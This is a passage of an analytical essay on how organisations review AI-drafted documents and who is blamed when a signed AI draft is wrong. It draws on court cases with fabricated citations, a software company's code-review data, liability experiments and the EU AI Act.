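In July 2025, two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, each withdrew an order after lawyers pointed out serious errors in it. In letters to Senator Charles Grassley that October, the judges explained that an intern for Neals had used ChatGPT for research, against the judge's policy, and that a law clerk for Wingate had used the AI tool Perplexity to help with drafting. Both judges said the orders had gone out without their office's usual review.

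This was a clear case of policy-practice decoupling. Whether the usual review would have caught the errors is unknown, though checking the citations should have exposed at least some of them. The orders still carried the judges' names, and readers could not tell them from orders that had gone through every step.

Wingate said he would have a second clerk review each draft and have staff attach a printed copy of every case it cites. Staff cannot print a case that does not exist, so they can supply the printouts only by confirming that each case is real. The printouts would do less to catch real cases that do not support the argument, since a clerk can print a case without reading it.

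### Certificates for court filings

In American federal courts, a lawyer's signature on a filing has long certified that the lawyer made a reasonable inquiry and believes the law supports the argument. Since 2023, some courts and judges have also required lawyers to disclose any use of AI or to certify that a person checked the citations.

More such rules appeared in 2026. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a change to one state's court rules requiring filings to include verification that the cited authorities "exist and are accurately cited". In Fulton County, next to Clayton, two judges issued standing orders in July, less than three months after the Payne decision. Ellerbe (2026) and Emadi (2026), both titled *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations*, apply to people without lawyers as well as attorneys, and both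 cover proposed orders, the kind of document that had gone wrong in Clayton County.

A certificate might work like a cockpit checklist, reminding a busy lawyer to look up each case just before she files. Some people without legal training may also learn from it that AI systems invent cases. The argument against it is that lawyers already had a duty to check. Leslie's appeal brief was subject to a rule about careful checking, and she broke it. A lawyer who signs one promise without reading it can sign a certificate the same way.

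A lawyer may also truthfully certify that an AI draft was checked when the check was weak. Some will compare the draft with the answers of a specialised research tool. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that leading legal research tools gave false information 17 to 33 percent of the time. Newer versions may do better, but looking up the case itself avoids the problem.

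The best-known record of failures is a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI.

| Date of count | Decisions listed | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | 712 | Bloomberg Government |
| Early May 2026 | 1,398 | Charlotin |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 (1,492 in the United States) | Vaquill |

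The first figure comes from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), which reported that courts had issued about 90 percent of those decisions in 2025. The second is from Charlotin himself, and the third is from Vaquill (2026), a company blog. The total tripled in less than ten months, but the database grew at a steady rate of about five decisions a day, both from December to May and from May to October.

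We cannot tell from these numbers whether certificates work. A steady flow of cases could mean that the new rules are holding back a problem that would otherwise have grown with the use of AI, or that the rules do nothing and courts write up only as many cases as they have time for. The count cannot be turned into a rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers drafted with AI. It also depends on how closely judges check. If courts start running every brief through a citation checker, the number of known cases will rise even if lawyers become more careful.

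Many of the people in the database had no office procedure to follow. In the early May copy, 28 of the 50 most recent entries involved people representing themselves, and 18 involved lawyers. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, left self-represented people out of its analysis to focus on lawyers, and warned that its sample was out of date almost immediately.

A better test is possible because many American courts assign cases to judges at random. In a court where only some judges require a certificate, a researcher could run the same citation checker on every filing in both groups to count all the errors, including those no judge noticed. If certificates work, filings before the judges who require them should contain fewer invented cases.

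### A software company that doubled its output

The numbers are better for software, because programmers' tools record who reviewed each change. A programmer submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before someone merges it into the product. The reviewer's approval is a sign-off, and a written comment is at least some evidence that she read the change.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. Their data covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold rise. By then the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI. The researchers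 attribute only part of the rise to AI, and their main estimate is that it multiplied pull requests by about 1.5.

The number of people reviewing did not keep pace. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times the earlier level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Review changed in several ways:

- The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent.
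- The share that a human reviewed with a written comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent.
- The share that humans approved without comment stayed at about 50 percent.
- The share that an automated AI reviewer examined rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. She seems to have had a fixed amount of attention to give, and she approved the extra work with just a click.

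Yet the usual signs of trouble did not appear. Developers still merged most pull requests, with the rate falling only from 91 to 85 percent. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

These results could mean that the company's review is still good enough, or that the company is releasing more faults and noticing a smaller share of them. In the first case, the automated reviewers may catch what humans used to catch, leaving people to comment on the risky changes. The second is possible because the company reverts a change only after someone notices a fault. The invented numbers below show how both cases could produce the same revert rate.

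| | Before | After, review still adequate | After, review weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted | 1,000 | 3,100 | 3,100 |
| Changes with a fault | 100 | 310 | 310 |
| Faults that review catches | 50 | 155 | 62 |
| Faults that someone later reverts | 20 | 62 | 62 |
| Faults that nobody notices | 30 | 93 | 186 |
| Reverts as a share of changes | 2% | 2% | 2% |

In the last column, review catches only a fifth of the faults instead of half. People also notice only a quarter of the faults that get through, down from 40 percent, perhaps because fewer of them have read the code. The company would see a steady 2 percent either way, but the weaker review leaves twice as many hidden faults.

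He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but say they "cannot rule out quality costs". The company could check for these by asking experienced engineers to re-examine a random sample of merged changes, including some that no human had reviewed.

Other research on code is mixed on whether people review AI work less closely. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that 79 percent of merged pull requests written by a human with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed AI pull requests less often than others, typically by about eight percentage points, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. Human comments per thousand lines of code fell for all kinds of pull request, which suggests that people were reviewing all code less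 closely.

By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five AI agents it examined drew more comments than human ones. A study by He and colleagues also found about 9 percent more comments from humans on AI-written changes than on other changes by the same author in the same month. These findings are compatible with a general decline in commenting, since reviewers can comment slightly more on AI changes than on human ones while commenting less on both than two years ago.

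Documents probably fare worse than code under the same pressure, because programmers can run automated tests and a bad enough fault will crash the software.

### Why successful reviews are hard to see

Scandals can't show whether review stops 10 percent of AI errors or 99 percent, because the errors that reviewers catch are rarely made public. When a reviewer deletes an invented source before a document goes out, no journalist writes about it and no court issues an opinion. The Deloitte letter mentions the errors its staff corrected only because the ones they missed had become a scandal.

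Known cases are also skewed towards errors that an outsider can prove. Anyone with a library catalogue can show that a book does not exist, but only someone who has read an article can show that it does not support a claim. Of the 50 most recent entries in the May copy of Charlotin's database, 42 involved fabricated material and 15 involved misrepresented real sources. AI systems may invent sources more often than they misrepresent real ones, or courts may notice inventions more easily. If the second explanation is right, a review form that covers only whether each source exists would prevent most of the embarrassment but miss many of the errors.

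A trial could avoid both problems. Researchers would give reviewers AI drafts with known errors and randomly assign each reviewer to use no form, a tick-box form, or a form that requires the source page for each claim. They would compare how many errors each group caught and how long it took. Chaturvedi and colleagues reviewed 122 studies of AI oversight, selected from 4,512 records in five databases up to March 2026, and found that researchers had mostly argued for oversight mechanisms without measuring them. Their search may have missed a trial like this, but an organisation choosing a review form for AI drafts has little evidence from tests to guide it.

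An organisation can collect some of its own evidence with fairly little effort by comparing drafts from before and after review, since the AI system's first draft is already saved. Few corrections could mean either that the drafts were good or that the reviewer didn't look, so the organisation would also need to plant some errors and check whether the reviewer catches them.

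## Who is blamed when a signed AI draft turns out wrong

When a review misses an error, somebody's name is still on the document. Suppose an AI system drafted the flood charity's briefing, a reviewer signed the form, and the council has now found the wrong figure. The reviewer points out that she ticked all four boxes truthfully, and she blames the form. The charity answers that it asked her to review the briefing and she signed to confirm that she had. The company that sold the AI system points them both to its terms, which make users responsible for checking the output.

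A signer can cite the signed form to shift blame to the procedure, the organisation can cite the same form to shift blame to the signer, and the vendor can cite it to shift blame to the user.

### Moral crumple zones

The charity's answer is fair if the reviewer had an afternoon to spend with the engineering study, but not if she had six minutes. With six minutes, she would be what Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although she had little control over it. Blaming her protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

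One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators switched off backup pumps that were supplying cooling water, which made the accident much worse. But no instrument showed them the water level directly, and the tank they used to estimate it stayed full throughout. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began, but had kept the reactor running. Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming it primarily on human error.

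In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Federal investigators found that its software had misidentified her and that the car's own emergency braking was switched off. The local police chief said early on that Uber was probably not at fault, but that he might seek charges against the safety driver, who sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged the company. Police records indicated that a television programme was streaming on her phone at the time, so she probably deserved some, but not all, of the blame.

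Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could not see the malfunction, and that investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the public heard of it.

Someone who signs an AI draft is easier to blame than those technicians, because she could have found the error by checking. But this also means she may have had real control. Anyone reviewing Deloitte's report, for example, could have searched for the books it cited. The term "moral crumple zone" fits better where an employer gave the signer no time to search, or no power to hold the document back.

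Elish chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often it happens. She also wrote about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability.

### Oversight rules as cover for a bad system

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that governments build this problem into their rules. He examined 41 policies, including laws and guidance documents, on how people should oversee algorithms in the public sector. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

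Green first objects that people are bad at this kind of oversight. They tend to defer to automated advice, even after training and explicit instructions to verify it. When they overrule an algorithm, they usually make the decision worse. He also objects that the rules reassure the public anyway, which lets agencies adopt systems they could not otherwise defend. If a system then causes harm, agency leaders and vendors can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the mistake.

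Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". A detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green holds the officers less responsible than the chief and the companies, because the latter had chosen to put such a system into use.

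The first objection applies only partly to documents. Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. A reviewer can't look up the outcome, and may predict it less accurately than the algorithm. But a person reviewing a document can check whether a book exists or what number an engineering study gives. Green's evidence is more relevant when a reviewer has to judge whether the briefing's whole argument is sound.

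The second objection applies more easily here because it requires only that a review's existence reassure outsiders. But Green supports it with individual cases and does not measure how often blame shifts this way.

Organisations can also benefit legally from claiming that a person was involved. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanwashing* that some rights under European data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation that adds a reviewer may escape some duties. British and European regulators have said that a rubber stamp does not count as human involvement, but an outsider would have trouble proving that a review was only a rubber stamp.

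Green proposes that agencies publicly justify an algorithm before adopting it, with evidence that the proposed oversight works. Before relying on its reviewer's signature, the charity could similarly plant errors in several AI drafts and count how many she catches.

### Whether following a procedure protects the signer

The closest experimental test is *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, in which 282 people acted as jurors in an invented malpractice case. An AI system correctly flagged a patient's brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a blood-thinning drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. Some participants, chosen at random, read that the radiologist had examined the scan once, after seeing the AI result. The rest read that the radiologist had examined it twice, before and after.

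When the radiologist did a single reading, 106 of 142 jurors (75 percent) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53 percent) when the radiologist did two. The difference is about 22 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, roughly 11 to 33). Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes jurors as almost 50 percent more likely to side against the radiologist after a single reading, but the counts above work out to 41 percent.

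The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in both versions, so the extra reading did not help the patient. It still moved some of the blame from the radiologist to the procedure. This may be reasonable, because the jurors had to decide whether the radiologist had met a duty of care, and someone who looks twice has arguably taken more care. But these jurors were told that both readings had taken place. Jurors in a real case might have only a record as evidence of this, and we can't tell from the study whether a record alone would have had the same effect.

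In an earlier study of 1,334 American adults, the same research group tested how an AI system's result affects blame, according to 2 Minute Medicine. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that participants thought a radiologist more culpable for missing an abnormality when AI had detected it. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that they judged the radiologist less harshly when also given the AI system's error rates.

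In those comparisons the AI system was right and the radiologist was wrong, whereas both are wrong when someone signs a faulty AI draft. The earlier study also tested a case in which both missed the bleeding, and jurors were less likely to hold the radiologist liable than when the AI system had found it. A reviewer who misses the same error as everyone else may similarly get some sympathy.

Two larger experiments tested whether people blame a doctor less for following AI advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults a case in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's treatment advice and the patient was harmed. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults and added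 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors.

In this case, the AI system recommended either a standard or a non-standard dose of a chemotherapy drug. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7. The table regroups the American averages by the dose the patient received.

| Dose received | Doctor followed the AI system | Doctor overruled it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
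| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

For the same dose and the same harm, Americans rated the doctor 0.42 points higher when the AI system had recommended that dose, a modest effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect was less consistent among German laypeople, at 0.30 points for the standard dose and 0.07 for the non-standard one.

If people judge documents the same way, they will blame a reviewer less for leaving an AI system's wrong figure alone than for replacing a figure and getting it wrong. That would discourage reviewers from correcting anything they were unsure about. Grayson Baird, who worked on the double-reading study, thinks radiologists already face similar pressure, because a mistaken disagreement with AI will count against them.

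Experience may reduce the pressure. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, an evaluation of chest X-ray software in Britain's health service, found that some radiologists were slightly wary of disagreeing with the software at first but soon became comfortable overruling it.

None of these experiments varied whether a completed review record existed. Researchers could show jurors the same wrong briefing with and without a signed form, and separately vary whether the reviewer had opened the source. This would show whether the form reduces blame even when the reviewer never opened the source and so could not have checked the briefing against it.

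### Reviewers who can only approve

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how responsible people feel when an AI system limits their choices. In their experiment, 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone in ten critical situations. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and an AI system disabled those it classed as unsafe, leaving participants with six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group. They had seven seconds to pick an action or reject them all. In the last situation every action led to a crash, and participants then rated their responsibility for it.

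People with only one available action felt much less responsible than those with two, four or six, and there was no significant difference among those three groups. The reported test statistic (H = 98.87) implies that the number of options explained about 36 percent of the variation in how participants' answers ranked, a large effect.

Those with one option could also reject it, but they did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice because rejecting the action would not have saved the drone. A reviewer is in a similar position if they may object to a briefing but know that the director will send it anyway.

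The study doesn't settle whether people without a real choice blamed the AI system more, because its abstract reports no change while its results section reports a significant but much smaller effect (H = 11.35). The experiment measured only the participants' own sense of responsibility. Outsiders may judge them differently, and an employer can blame a reviewer for a document she never felt able to stop.

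### How courts have divided the blame

Courts dealing with false AI citations have mostly held lawyers responsible for what they file, even when another person or an AI tool did the research. The leading English case is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, which the High Court decided in June 2025.

In *Ayinde*, a junior barrister cited five cases that did not exist in a housing claim. She denied relying on AI, but the judges rejected her explanation. They decided that her conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings but did not start any, partly because she was junior and because questions remained about the people who had trained and supervised her. They referred both her and the solicitor who had instructed her to their professional regulators. In the second case, a solicitor relied on legal research that his client had done with AI. Of the 45 cases cited, 18 did not exist, and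 the court referred the solicitor to his regulator too.

The judges also said that guidance on AI alone was not enough. Heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners of law firms had to take practical steps to ensure that lawyers followed it, and in future the court would ask whether they had done so. This shifts some of the blame back to the organisation.

American judges have penalised people who signed documents without reading them. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a federal judge in Wyoming fined a lawyer $3,000 for using AI to draft a filing that cited invented cases. The judge also fined two of the lawyer's colleagues $1,000 each because their signatures were on the filing and they had not read it.

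Judges have disagreed about whether the firm should share the blame. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from the case. One had used ChatGPT to find citations, and another was the head of their practice group. The judge did not penalise their firm, because she found it had acted reasonably to prevent this kind of misconduct.

In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a California case, a lawyer sent colleagues at another firm an outline containing false citations generated by AI, and nobody checked them. A retired judge appointed by the court to manage disputes in the case ordered the two firms to pay about $31,000 but did not penalise any individual lawyer.

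The person who signs doesn't always fare worst. In the Georgia murder case, the state's Supreme Court sanctioned the prosecutor who drafted the order, while the trial judge who issued it only had to replace it.

A completed review form would probably not have helped most of these lawyers. Their signatures already certified that they had made a reasonable inquiry, and the invented cases showed that they had not. But lawyers owe duties directly to the court, which can discipline them, while the charity's reviewer would usually answer to her employer, which has an interest in the outcome and may have set her workload.

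### Vendors, users and the EU AI Act

None of those rulings penalised the company whose software had generated the fake cases. The vendors were not parties to the proceedings, and a court's disciplinary powers mainly cover the lawyers before it, so the rulings don't show that the vendors were blameless.

Vendors also use their contracts to make customers responsible for checking. OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use, for example, required users to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, before using or sharing it. A signed review form can help a vendor because it shows that the customer accepted the job of checking and claimed to have done it.

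*Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41 percent of respondents expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for harm involving an AI system. The same share favoured dividing responsibility between the radiologist and the manufacturer.

A revised European directive extends product liability to software sold from December 2026, but it mainly covers individuals' injuries, property damage and lost data. A council that wasted money because of a wrong briefing would have to rely on other law, such as its contract with the charity.

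The EU AI Act gives vendors and users separate oversight duties for high-risk systems. Under Article 14, a vendor must design the system so that people can understand its limits, recognise when it malfunctions, stay alert to the risk of over-relying on it, and override or stop it. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If both met these duties, neither could easily claim that everything had depended on the reviewer.

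These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act's list includes systems that help judges research and interpret the law, but not ordinary office drafting, so the flood briefing would probably fall outside it.

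Another part of the Act could apply to the briefing. An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless the text has gone through human review and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. This exemption encourages organisations to make somebody answerable for the text, but it also gives them a reason to claim a review that hardly took place, much as the data protection rule that Wilson and colleagues criticise does.

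### The case for naming a signer

There is still good reason for a named person to sign an AI draft. A reviewer who knows she may be blamed for an error has a reason to look for it. She can also refuse to sign, and other people know whom to ask about a doubtful figure. If a whole team approves the briefing, each member can rely on the others to check it, as the first reviewer relied on her colleague in the earlier calculation.

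These benefits depend on what the signer can do. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) say organisations must assign oversight deliberately, to people who can recognise a problem and have the power to act on it. They warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for harm they have no means to prevent. They propose a framework without testing whether it reduces errors, but its requirements are a sensible minimum to meet before asking somebody to sign.

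The reviewer needs enough time to finish the check, however many briefings the AI system produces. She needs enough expertise to notice, for instance, that the study counts the homes the barrier would protect while the briefing counts all the homes in the flood zone. She also needs the sources and a note of which passages AI wrote or changed, including late changes like those at Deloitte.

Finally, she needs the authority to say no. Her refusal should stop the briefing until somebody resolves the problem or a more senior person takes over responsibility in writing.

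Few people in an organisation have all four. The reviewer may have the expertise and the sources, while the director controls the deadline and decides whether the briefing goes out. The charity could therefore ask the reviewer to sign for the figures she compared with their sources and list any she did not reach. The director would sign for the decision to publish and for the time the reviewer had. If the reviewer had no time to check the figure that turned out wrong, the director's signature would be the relevant one.
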